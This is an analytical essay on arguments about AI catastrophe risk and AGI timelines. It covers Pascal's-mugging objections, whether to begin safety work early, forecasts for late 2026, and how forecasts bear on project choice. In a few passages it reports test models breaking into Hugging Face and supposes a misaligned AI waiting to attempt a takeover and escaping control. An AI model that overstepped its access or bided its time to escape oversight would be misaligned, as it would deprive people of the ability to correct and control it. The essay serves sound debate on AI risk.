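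The 25% figure would justify slow preparation, such as training researchers and setting up institutions, but not hurrying. A 2.5% chance in the coming decade is well above Chappell's threshold, though that figure is for AGI, and superintelligence may take longer. A 0.5% chance is below the threshold, but his argument may still hold, because he says that 1% "easily" qualifies and leaves room for lower figures. With Carlsmith's 7.9%, a 0.5% chance of AGI becomes a risk of catastrophe of about 1 in 2,500. A government could reasonably fund research to reduce a risk of that size, but banning AI development would be much harder to justify. A donor choosing between charities would need to know what the money could achieve.

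Another critic of Chappell's argument guessed that the risk of human extinction over the next ten years is 1 in 10 million. This critic supported some investigation and precaution but did not consider more of it urgent. The guess is remarkably confident, because anyone who combines it with a 0.5% chance of AGI in that decade must believe that AGI, if it came, would have at most a 1 in 50,000 chance of killing everyone before the decade ended. The critic defended the number by saying they knew of no quantitative empirical model that suggested otherwise, which is a poor reason to settle on one so low.

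fergusq's other objections were that AI safety is neither neglected nor tractable. Neglect matters less to Chappell than it would to a charity. If companies and governments already fund plenty of safety research, they are doing what he recommends, and his conclusion is still true. Tractability matters more, since there is no point in investigating something if nobody can learn anything from it. Chappell said that he didn't know enough about safety research to comment. How much early work can achieve is a large dispute of its own, but finding out whether a problem is tractable is also a kind of investigation, so at least this part of his conclusion survives.

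### Is this Pascal's mugging?

If a 1% chance is enough to act on, perhaps a one in a billion chance is too, provided the stakes are high enough. Blaise Pascal argued in the 17th century that people should believe in God because they would lose little if they were wrong and gain an eternity in heaven if they were right. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises something enormous in return. You are almost sure he is lying, but he can keep raising the promise until handing over your wallet has the higher expected value.

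The EA Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* describes one reply, which is that the chance of anyone having power over 10ⁿ people should be roughly 1 in 10ⁿ, so the mugger gains nothing by promising more. This works against invented stakes, but the dispute over AI is about how much evidence there is.

The writer Cory Doctorow (2026) brings the charge against Bengio in *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers*. On a panel in Montreal, Bengio repeatedly argued that because superhuman AI might do terrible harm, it was wildly irresponsible not to take measures against it. Doctorow objects by asking, "how do you know when you've lost?" He says that people have already spent more than $1.4 trillion trying to create superintelligence and will always find a reason to spend more.

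This objection doesn't work against Bengio, because the money has gone into building AI and Bengio wants people to be careful about what they build. It is a fairer objection to Chappell, because in 2046 we might still be unable to say with confidence that superintelligence is more than a decade away. Low forecasts are also very hard to disprove. If a decade passed without AGI, the commenter who started from 25% would lower the estimate for the rest of the century only to about 23%. Precautions that rest on Chappell's premise should therefore be ones we can sustain for a long time.

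Another participant in the forum discussion worried that the argument proves too much. Far more professors believe in Hinduism than in near-term AGI, and the stakes there are also very large, so the same reasoning might require everyone to give Hinduism more than a 1% chance of being true. Chappell's side answered that AGI requires nothing supernatural, and that some of the world's largest and most innovative companies are trying to build it.

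Lewis (2023), in "Most\*, small probabilities aren't pascalian", argues that the worry about Pascal's mugging does not apply to risks above a rough limit of one in a million, because people routinely guard against them. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million, yet pilots rehearse it in simulators and most people admire them for it. By this standard, neither 1 in 1,270 nor 1 in 10,000 is close to being a Pascal's mugging.

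People who work on AI safety usually have far higher numbers in mind. In *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, the blogger Ozy Brennan reports asking some of them how likely humanity is to go extinct in the next decade and getting answers such as 10%, 20% and 50%. Brennan's own guess was perhaps 1%, roughly the share of Americans who are in prison or jail. One reader replied that critics mean a different probability, the tiny chance that the future will contain septillions of people. That is a problem for arguments that depend on the far future, which Chappell's argument does not.

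In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2026) argues that whether something is a Pascal's mugging depends on the probability that your action makes a difference, not on how high the risk is. Suppose God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or to hell. A stranger offers to fix the coin in exchange for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but this is still a mugging, because the stranger almost certainly can't do what he promises.

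Thornley is right, and this is a problem for individuals. Suppose the total risk is 1 in 1,270 and a field of 5,000 people can remove a tenth of it. Together they reduce the risk by about 1 in 12,700, which is well above Lewis's limit, but each person's share is about 1 in 63 million, which is far below it. If the total risk were 10%, each share would be 1 in 500,000. Thornley thinks the chances are high enough for his readers, who are at most about four introductions away from presidents and the heads of AI companies, but supporters of almost any cause could say the same.

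A better reply, from a commenter on Thornley's essay, is that many small actions can add up to a significant change. Lewis estimates, for example, that failing to look both ways when crossing the road carries a risk of serious injury of about 8 in a million each time. Someone who dismissed that risk once a day for 80 years would have about a 20% chance of being hit. People who ignored every small probability would therefore ignore large risks that build up from many small ones.

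This reply assumes that the actions mostly help. Another reader of Thornley's essay pointed out that a small chance of averting catastrophe comes with a small chance of causing it, and that most people in the field think some respected projects are making things worse, though they disagree about which ones. The philosophers Hiller and Hasan give the mugger a related answer, that you may discount the tiny chance of a huge reward if refusing gives you equally good chances of other rewards you aren't thinking about. The charge of mugging is therefore most convincing when nobody can tell whether a project helps or harms.

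### Investigation, precaution and priority

Ngo is stricter than Lewis. He warns against claiming that AI safety should be a major priority even if the chance of catastrophe is much less than 1%. If the chance were that low, he says, the arguments would probably contain some basic confusion that people would need to clear up before they could start making AI safer.

Chappell's argument doesn't show that AI safety should take priority over other problems, whatever the probability, because it doesn't compare them. Doctorow could accept every premise and still worry more about layoffs and the collapse of an AI stock bubble. The argument also doesn't favour a particular policy, because Chappell is only addressing people who think AI safety isn't worth discussing at all.

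Writers who start from uncertainty often ask for much more. Brennan wants to make it illegal to deploy advanced AI that hasn't been verified as aligned. Hanson complains that Russell seems to ask for a few people to look into the problem but actually wants the whole field to stop building machines that optimise a fixed objective and to build ones that infer what all humans prefer. Either proposal might be right, but a 1% chance of superintelligence isn't enough to justify either one. That also depends on how much the proposal would reduce the risk and what people would lose by adopting it, including the benefits of AI they would have to delay or give up.

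Research into the risk is much easier to justify with so few premises, because it costs less and may show that the worry is mistaken. By the end of his 2020 report, Ngo considered analysing the arguments for AI safety more valuable and more neglected than technical safety research. He had given up full-time technical work for a PhD that would let him analyse them.

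## Would the case survive if AGI were decades away?

Chappell's argument requires only a small chance that superintelligence arrives within ten years, but some people don't accept even that. If they are right, and AGI is at least thirty years away, is there still a reason to work on its safety now?

The date alone can't settle this, because it also matters how long the work takes. If AGI arrives in T years, the safety work takes W years, and people put off starting for D years, they finish in time only if

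D + W < T.

If AGI is fifty years away, people can wait thirty years to start safety work that takes twenty, but they are already too late if the work takes sixty. Forecasts estimate when AGI will arrive, but nobody has a good estimate of how long the safety work will take. Bengio expects laws and treaties to take years or decades, and technical problems can take even longer to solve. People still die of cancer, for example, even though researchers have plenty of money and patients to study.

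Some people who worry about superintelligence think it makes no difference whether it comes in five years or in forty, as long as it comes within our lifetimes. That is a reasonable test of whether to care, since a disaster in 2065 would kill many people alive today, but it is a poor guide to when to start work, which also depends on how long the problem takes to solve. A problem that takes two years to solve can wait for decades even if it threatens everyone, while one that takes sixty years needs attention even if only our grandchildren will face it.

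### What ten years of delay would cost

The following numbers are invented, to illustrate how the date and the length of the work interact. Suppose the safety work takes 20 years. AGI has the same chance of arriving in each year, about 2.3% if it hasn't arrived already, which gives a median of 30 years. The chance that it arrives within t years is then

1 − 0.5^(t/30).

If people start now, they finish in year 20, and the chance that AGI comes first is 37%. If they start in ten years, they finish in year 30, and that chance rises by 13 percentage points to 50%, even though AGI will probably not arrive for decades.

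Early work may achieve less than later work. If the first ten years are only half as productive, they produce five years' worth of progress. The remaining fifteen years' worth takes until year 25, and the probability that AGI arrives before then is 44%. Starting now is still better than waiting, but the advantage shrinks from 13 percentage points to 6, and it would disappear only if the early work produced no progress.

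The same calculation with later dates gives these chances that AGI arrives before people finish the work:

| Median arrival of AGI | Start now | Start now, first ten years half as productive | Start in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 37% | 44% | 50% |
| 60 years | 21% | 25% | 29% |
| 100 years | 13% | 16% | 19% |

Even if the median arrival date for AGI is a century away, waiting ten years adds about six percentage points to the chance that AGI arrives before the work is finished. If AGI arriving first led to catastrophe in one case out of ten, and finishing the work removed the danger, the delay would add 1.3 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe in the first row and 0.6 in the last.

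Hanson would reject the assumption of a constant yearly chance. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he says the chance in a given year depends on how "lumpy" progress is, meaning how much of it comes in a few big jumps. If AGI could appear in one jump, an average wait of two centuries would still leave a 0.5% chance of it appearing next year, which he agrees would be high enough to act on. But he thinks most innovation consists of many small steps. The best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800 onwards. If AI improves in the same way and is only halfway to human level, AGI might take 10% more or less time than expected, but it won't arrive next year.

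The example can be changed to fit Hanson's view by supposing that AGI is certain to arrive between 27 and 33 years from now, and is equally likely at any point in between. Waiting up to seven years to start is then safe. Each further year of delay adds about 17 percentage points to the risk, which reaches 50% after ten years, as before. Smooth progress lets people delay safely, but only if they know the arrival date to within a few years. Hanson himself warns that people are overconfident about abstract and distant things.

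His own estimate was that AGI is at least a century away. That looks much less plausible now than it did in 2019, but the case for waiting should be strongest if AGI is that far off.

### The case for waiting

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known version of that case in a 2015 interview in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. Ng said he doesn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he doesn't work on overpopulation on Mars. In a few hundred years, he said, Mars may be crowded and polluted, and people may be dying there, but nobody can do anything productive about it today. Evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and "I don't know how to productively work on that". *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported him making the same comparison at a San Francisco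 conference a year later.

Ng also thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms from those of 2015. By then, translation programs had been trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they translated far worse than people who had read a fraction as much. If human-level AI will work differently, research on today's machines may turn out to be irrelevant.

Overpopulation is an unusually safe problem to leave for later, though. A colony of 1,000 people growing by 3% a year would need more than 230 years to reach a million, and its government could track the population throughout. Ng's comparison is good if AI will give that much warning.

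In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Their argument relies less on how far off AGI is than on how little anyone can predict. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, they argue, it would have been useful to think about what an industrial world would look like, but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. Likewise, they think people should now prepare for AI that is far more advanced than today's but still under human control, and leave whatever comes after that to those who will be closer to it. According to the legal review Jotwell's summary of their position, anything done now to prevent catastrophes from AGI would aim at the wrong targets.

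The analogy is imperfect because nobody in 1780 was trying to build a computer, whereas several of the world's largest companies are trying to build AGI and can describe roughly what it should do. That makes it possible to ask who should be allowed to run such a system, or how anyone would notice that it was misbehaving. But engineers can't fix a system's faults from a description of what it will do; they need its design. Narayanan and Kapoor's point is therefore a stronger argument against detailed technical work than against general preparation.

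Hanson asks us to imagine giving people in the year 1000 the job of dealing with nuclear war, social media addiction or invasions of privacy by the police. It would have been crazy for them to found a field of nuclear conflict studies, he argues, because a field is only worth building shortly before people need it. He thinks useful work on future problems usually starts from concrete designs, and he expects to see concrete signs of trouble with AI before it is too late. Starting early also uses up resources that he would rather save until people know more. And if the public hears about the dangers of AI for decades before they become acute, it may learn to ignore the warnings.

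As Hanson recognises, the force of the comparison depends on how long a field takes to build relative to the time left. In the year 1000, the time left was perhaps a hundred times as long as the time needed to build the field. If a field takes ten years to build and AGI is thirty years away, the time left is three times as long, and the research itself still has to fit into the remaining twenty years. If AGI were three hundred years away, Hanson would be right.

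The prospect of better tools is a weaker reason to wait than it seems, since people who start now will get those tools too. Suppose that in the first example, a new method doubles everyone's speed from year ten. Those who started at once have ten years of work left at that point and finish in year 15, while those who waited finish in year 20. The probability that AGI arrives before they finish is 29% for those who started at once and 37% for those who waited. The new method halves the head start, but those who started at once still finish five years earlier. The case for waiting therefore has to depend on what else people could do with the money and the careers, or on the early work being close to useless.

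### Why dealing with problems as they arise may fail

People who would rather wait usually expect society to adapt once the problems become visible. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes and automated high-frequency trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too fast. This worked because prices soon recovered and regulators could learn from the crash. People might learn from smaller AI accidents in the same way, but after a permanent loss of control they would have no chance to apply the lessons.

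People also don't reliably solve a problem once it is obvious. Pandemics, nuclear war and climate change have been obvious dangers for decades. Some of the obstacles are political. The Soviet Union ratified the 1970s treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly kept developing them. A company that released a dangerous AI would keep the profits if all went well, but everyone would share the damage if it didn't.

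Even if AGI is decades away, the warning could be short. AGI might come from a new kind of algorithm that a few researchers slowly improve over the next thirty years. For most of that time it would perform worse than the systems already on sale, so hardly anyone outside the field would pay attention. Once it overtook them, companies would move it onto the chips and software they already own, and it would start to cause trouble that everyone could see. People might then have a couple of years to adapt before the system could escape human control.

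If people wait for a warning that AGI is near before they start safety work, the arrival date no longer matters. They finish in time only if the work takes less time than the warning gives them. If the work takes twenty years, a warning two years ahead is too late, whether it comes in 2030 or 2090.

There might also be no weak, failed takeover attempt to warn us. People who plan a coup usually wait until they expect to succeed, and a misaligned AI that could plan well might do the same. The evidence so far is more reassuring, since the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face during a test did not wait, and people found out. But such incidents come from systems still too weak to take control, and nobody knows how many attempts went unnoticed.

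None of this proves that the warning will be short. If AI spreads through the economy as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, people may have many years of minor accidents to learn from. But anyone who decides to wait is counting on having those years, and a distant date for AGI doesn't make that more likely.

Researchers can do some useful work in the meantime, though Ng could reply otherwise, because some questions don't depend on AGI's final design. If AGI learns from rewards, as many systems do now, its designers will have to choose the rewards, and researchers can already study how rewards shape what a system ends up pursuing. They learned something about this even from a tiny program in a video game, the agent that ran to the coin's old position. Knowing more about how a future AGI will model the world might not help much with this, because a system can understand the world very well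 and still have the wrong aims. How far lessons from small systems will carry over is uncertain, but they only have to be worth more than they cost to justify starting now.

### The dispute over preparing for distant risks

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years. The last part of *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, still considers much later dates. Narayanan and Kapoor give no date for what follows their period of normal technology. The group guesses from their analogy that they have 50 to 100 years in mind, and asks what people should do about a crisis that far away.

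Its answer is that we blame earlier generations for failing to prepare. We wish they had built nuclear power stations before climate change became urgent, and had limited the American federal debt, which has reached $36 trillion. We also wish doctors had prescribed fewer antibiotics before bacteria became resistant, and cities had built more houses before most people could no longer afford one. If AGI is as far off as Narayanan and Kapoor think, it will be "a problem for our children", and leaving them unprepared would be a betrayal.

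These examples show that delay can be harmful, but they are easier cases than AI. In each, the remedy was simple to describe decades ago: building power stations, spending less, prescribing less, or building houses, whereas nobody can yet describe the remedy for misaligned AGI. The list also includes only problems that did arrive. It leaves out cases where failing to prepare did no harm because the crisis never came, and cases where people wasted money preparing for the wrong crisis.

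AI Futures Project concedes that distant risks are harder to foresee and prevent, so the benefits of acting early must be discounted. It is hard to disagree with its modest claim that some benefit remains after discounting, and that some basic steps against a sufficiently terrible risk are worth taking.

In their guide to "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor say that no one can meaningfully anticipate or prepare for the more distant future. Yet the original essay recommends many "no regret" policies that would help however AI develops. These include funding more research on AI risks, hiring technical experts into government, building early warning systems and protecting whistleblowers. Someone who expected AGI in fifty years and feared it would want most of the same policies.

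The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) opposes restrictions on what companies may release, arguing that they need a stronger justification when the harm is only anticipated. It favors investing in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. A long timeline supports this position, since a ban imposed today would deprive people of the benefits of AI for decades before it prevented anything. But the paper also admits that the American government's record on resilience has been underwhelming, and that the government has yet to act even on measures that both camps support. If governments are this slow to take cheap precautions, it is harder to trust them to adapt quickly when a crisis begins.

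### Which work is better done early

If early work is worth something, we still have to decide which work to do. The philosopher Toby Ord gave a useful answer in his 2014 paper *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. He starts with an argument for delay, which he calls nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take. Someone who spends ten years working to make self-improving AI safer may later find that a different part of AI was more dangerous, that regulation mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway.

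Four considerations favour starting early. A movement heading in the wrong direction gains more the sooner it changes course. Education and better organisation bring benefits for longer if they come first. Early effort can also bring in more people and money. Ord thinks an hour spent recruiting others could well produce a hundred hours of work later, although he warns that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse. Finally, some research has to happen in sequence, like building the storeys of a skyscraper, so hiring more people at the end won't make up for a late start. Ord is least sure about this last point. The examples he knows from business suggest a head start of a couple of years at most.

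He concludes that people should first set the direction, train, recruit and collect flexible resources, and leave most research on specific dangers until later. He thinks it quite plausible that specific research done now has less than a tenth of the value it would have later, and that work on growth or direction has ten times as much.

These figures are guesses, but they make a large difference in the example with a median of 30 years. If people spend the first ten years on research that is only a tenth as productive, they finish in year 29 and have a 49% chance that AGI comes first, which is almost no better than waiting. If they spend those years on doubling the field's later speed, they start the research in year ten and finish in year 20. The chance that AGI comes first is then 37%, the same as if they started fully productive research today. The second result assumes that twice as many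 researchers work twice as fast, which is false wherever the research has to happen in sequence.

Ord's simplest example of growth is investing the money, which at a few per cent a year would buy twice as much labour in two or three decades. But with a median of 30 years, there is a 44% chance that AGI will have arrived by year 25, when the money has doubled. Given that chance, the investment is worth on average only 1.12 times as much as the same money today, even before allowing for the time it takes to spend it well. With a median of a century, it is worth 1.68 times as much, so saving is a much better plan for people who agree with Hanson about the date.

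Ord allows for some specific research early on, to find out whether a risk is real, to earn academic respect, and because a movement that stays abstract for too long will struggle to keep its supporters. Another reason, which he doesn't mention, is that the research could otherwise be postponed indefinitely. He was writing when surveys of experts put a 50% chance of human-level AI at 2040 or 2050, and he recommended about a decade of preparation before the focus moved to research. That decade is over. Someone who still thinks AGI is thirty years away could use his reasoning to put the research off for another ten years, and could keep doing so for as long as their forecast stayed at thirty years.

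### What a long timeline leaves standing

The conclusion that the risk is serious survives best, because it doesn't depend on AGI arriving early. It requires that AGI has a real chance of arriving eventually, and that nobody can count on the safety problem being solved by then without special effort.

The case for working on AI safety now must meet a stricter condition. Some useful part of the work must take longer than the warning people can count on getting, and it must be possible to start that part before anyone knows how AGI will be designed. Training researchers, building expertise in government and studying how training shapes a system's aims all plausibly qualify, but writing detailed safety rules for machines that nobody has designed does not. If AGI is thirty or fifty years away, the condition is probably met. If it is three hundred years away, Ng and Hanson have the stronger argument,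 and a handful of people keeping watch would be enough.

If AGI were decades away, the conclusion that AI safety should come before other problems would need much more support. Money for AI safety could be invested until AGI is closer, but people dying of a preventable disease this year need help now. Hanson thinks those who study the future should divide their attention among scenarios roughly according to how likely each one is, with some extra for the extreme ones, and that AI already gets far too large a share. To answer him, an advocate with a long timeline would have to show that the field is still so small that one more person joining now would make an unusually large difference later. This will be hard to show if the field is growing quickly anyway.

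## What do timelines change about what should be done?

The reason for working on AI safety may not depend on when AGI arrives, but the choice of project does, so it helps to know what forecasters now expect.

### Where forecasts stand in late 2026

Many forecasts rely on measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the time horizon on mostly software tasks now doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models have reached 27 hours. If that pace continued, the time horizon could reach a working year of 2,000 hours by autumn 2028.

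The trend may not carry over to work whose results are hard to check. METR also asked models to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compares time horizons estimated from METR's trend with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. The estimated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If real-world horizons also doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would mean that real work was only a year and a half behind the trend. But Naam finds that OpenAI's horizon has grown much more slowly, in which case the delay keeps getting longer.

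Measurement errors matter less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is about four months of progress at the current rate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

Forecasters also set different thresholds for AGI. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, talks about "Minimal AGI", an AI that can do the mental tasks people can typically do. The news site Digg reported in November that he thinks it has a more than 50% chance of arriving before 2028, and provisionally estimates 65%. His co-founder Demis Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, and Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that he expects it in two to three years.

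The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has a higher threshold in mind. Earlier this year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind largely because AI has advanced so quickly in mathematics.

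The AI Futures Project has even shorter timelines. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that 2027 will probably see an AI researcher so good that a company would choose it over the world's best human team working without AI. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government arrives within a year, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

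Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a longer timeline. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation hosted by Patel (2026) and published on 27 November, he gave 2040 as his median for full automation. He put the chance that AI doing AI research would produce extreme superintelligence within three years at 10–20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put it at more than 50%.

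Some of these forecasts are compatible. AI could do a typical person's mental tasks by 2028, as Legg expects, and still not take over every job until 2040. But Erdil and Kokotajlo do disagree, because they give different probabilities for roughly the same event.

### Planning for a wide range of dates

In his 2014 paper, Toby Ord advised leaving most research on specific dangers until later. This year he wrote *Broad Timelines* for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. In it, he forecasts when there will be AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned. His median is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred, and he puts the chance of such AI within five years at about one in five.

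Ord thinks everyone should have a distribution of roughly this shape. Well-informed people disagree so much that anyone who settles on a narrow range of years must think the others are very unlikely to see things more clearly. Many of these people are unsure themselves. Each of the leading forecasts that the research group Epoch AI collected in 2023 had an 80% interval at least 50 years wide.

Those forecasts are old, and several experts would give narrower ranges now. The changes in the AI Futures Project's views within one year support Ord better. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) judged that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in the group's scenario of a takeoff in 2027. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automation of programming at a leading company from late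 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change. By November the group expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence. In August, even Kokotajlo's model had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration as large as the group inferred from that report.

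These were careful people responding to evidence, but a student who started a PhD in February and changed plans with each revision would have changed them several times within the first year.

A single date is a poor basis for a plan, even for someone whose forecast never changes. Ord illustrates this with an earlier forecast by Kokotajlo, which gave a 28% chance that transformative AI would arrive in the current American presidential term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for later ones. The next term was the most likely, but a plan that worked only then would have had a 65% chance of being useless.

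Ord warns politicians against two mistakes. One is to pick whichever credible date suits them, like a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The other is to wait until the uncertainty clears up, which may not happen before AGI arrives.

Ord also shows how to allow for an early date without treating it as certain. A book needs about five years to have an effect. If there is a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives first, the book keeps 80% of its expected value. To be a better choice than a project with immediate effects, it would have to do more than 1.25 times as much good if AI does not arrive first. If the chance of early arrival is 60%, it would have to do more than 2.5 times as much. Ord says a person's best option is often several times better than the second best, so the book might be the better choice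 even then.

His own estimates now look rather late. His interval implies a 10% chance within three years, which is at the bottom of Erdil's range, although Erdil was talking about a more extreme kind of AI. His reasoning works just as well with earlier dates, but those dates would make it less supportive of slow projects.

### When effort counts for more

The calculation for the book covers only whether it appears in time, but how much a project achieves may also depend on when AI arrives. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) defines leverage as the expected impact of an effort if AI arrives at a particular time. It compares three dates by which AI might do all AI research and development without people.

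If AGI arrives by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very likely have built it. Progress will then be fast, governments will have prepared little, and few people will be working on AI safety, so each person who can help may achieve a lot. Donations will be less useful because new organisations will have no time to hire and train people.

If AGI arrives in 2035 rather than 2027, society will have eight more years to get used to AI, and the safety field will have more money and knowledge. Forethought says the effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, its resources would grow two- to sixfold over those eight years. But governments and other funders will also have had more time to act, so each contribution may matter less.

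By 2045, China and the United States will be about equally likely to lead in AI. Takeoff will probably be slower, which may leave time to put large numbers of human-level AIs to work on safety. People who now have contacts inside American AI companies may have much less influence, especially if the important work happens in China.

Leverage also depends on how good the future would be if people avoided an AI takeover. Preventing a takeover achieves less if a small group then seizes power anyway. Two Forethought researchers separately estimated the value of a future without a takeover, and both put it highest if AGI arrives in 2035. One put it 29% higher than for 2027, and the other 54% higher. The researchers thought very early AGI would make an extreme concentration of power more likely, while very late AGI would give authoritarian governments more influence.

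These estimates are shaky. By one researcher's estimate, the future is worth 1.93 times as much in 2035 as in 2045, but the probabilities in the note multiply out to about 1.75. The researchers say that on a different day they might have ranked 2027 first.

Forethought concludes that efforts to prevent a takeover probably have the most leverage if AI arrives in two to ten years, and that efforts to improve the future in other ways probably have the most if it takes longer. For preventing a takeover, it recommends that people who can do the work immediately concentrate on the early part of the two-to-ten-year range, and funders on the later part.

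The note deliberately leaves out how likely each date is, but a decision also depends on those probabilities. Suppose a researcher and a donor each put 30% on AGI arriving in 2027, 50% on 2035 and 20% on later dates. Based on probability alone, both should plan for 2035. The table adds one of Forethought's estimates of the value of the future, where the best outcome counts as 1, and invented figures for how much each person could reduce the risk of takeover.

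| | 2027 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 30% | 50% |
| Value of the future without a takeover | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Risk the researcher could remove (chances in a million) | 3 | 1 |
| Researcher: probability × risk removed × value | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Risk the donor could remove (chances in a million) | 1 | 2 |
| Donor: probability × risk removed × value | 0.06 | 0.27 |

The researcher should plan for 2027, even though 2035 is more likely, while the donor should still plan for 2035. Planning for 2027 is better for the researcher only if they can remove more than 2.1 times as much risk in 2027 as in 2035. Being able to remove 29% more would be enough only if the two dates were equally probable. If the researcher cares only about preventing a takeover, and not about how good the future is afterwards, the threshold is 1.7 times instead of 2.1.

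Suppose both people read the AI Futures Project's November forecast and raise their probability for 2027 to 60%, leaving 30% for 2035. The researcher's choice becomes easy, but the donor should still plan for 2035, which scores 0.16 against 0.13 for 2027. A big change in the forecast therefore doesn't have to change what a particular person does. Most real projects would help at more than one date, so a fair comparison would add up each project's results across all the dates.

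### Which work depends on the date

If AGI is likely to arrive soon, there is a stronger case for work that uses methods researchers already have, such as writing detailed plans for making the next models safer, or testing and monitoring the systems that companies are about to release. Much of this work will be out of date if AGI comes in 2045 from different companies with different technology. Some of the benefit will last, because people who spend two years on urgent problems become experienced researchers.

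Emergency rules depend even more on the date. Lifland and colleagues want the whole industry to pause or slow down a lot, followed by an international agreement, because they don't think companies are on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. Christiano wants to pause progress on the algorithms behind the most advanced AI until security and alignment are ready. Even a hasty rule might be better than none if such systems are a year away, but with twenty years governments have time to write a better one.

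Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. But he and Kokotajlo agree that society needs a workable plan either way, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it will need a treaty. Timelines alone don't explain their disagreement about the pause, because they also disagree about how well powerful AIs are likely to treat people.

A government could avoid part of this dispute by tying a rule to what AI can do. For example, it could now prepare a pause that would take effect only when AI can run a company's research without people. The rule would then be ready whether AI reached that point in 2027 or 2045. But someone would have to notice when AI had reached it, and METR finds that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

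Work that takes many years to produce results is useful only if AGI arrives late enough. Forethought's examples include reaching out to school and university students, supporting politicians who still hold junior offices, and building up AI safety research in China. Ord adds doing foundational research, getting PhDs and starting new fields. When he first met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called "AI governance", and Ord didn't know what the term meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments want their advice. Someone certain in 2016 that AGI would arrive by 2020 would have advised Dafoe against trying to found it.

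Ord's advice is mainly about how the field should divide its effort between urgent and slow work. An individual has to choose between them, but a field with a few thousand people can do both. He suspects that the people already working on advanced AI do too little work that takes five years or more to produce results.

### Is there a single date to plan for?

In *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* (2025), Stephen Casper rejects the assumption behind the calculations so far, that safety is a job people must finish before AI arrives. He objects to the question "What are your timelines?" because it suggests a critical moment at which humanity either secures a safe future or fails to. He thinks big technological challenges usually come as a series of developments that test how well people adapt.

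Casper argues that if AI transforms the world and humanity survives, either one group will control the technology or it will spread. He thinks it will spread, as earlier technologies did. In the 1940s, nuclear weapons could have allowed one country to control the world, but no country took control. Once many people have powerful AI, some will be reckless or malicious, and an AI that does exactly what such people want is still dangerous. Nuclear weapons already do what their owners want, and the remaining danger comes from governments. So he would prioritize government expertise, transparency, accountability and disaster preparedness over technical alignment.

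One commenter replied that safe institutions would still need safe technology. A laboratory in Wuhan studies potential pandemic viruses with inadequate precautions, but inventing better precautions is not a waste of time. Casper answered that existing alignment methods are more likely than not good enough. This is the weakest part of his case, because if he is wrong, good institutions will be supervising machines that nobody knows how to control.

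Another commenter expected a decisive period of at most a few decades, after which systems much smarter than people would change the institutions beyond recognition. Casper doubts that human institutions will lose control this way. So the two disagree about how powerful AI will become, and a better forecast of when AGI arrives wouldn't settle that.

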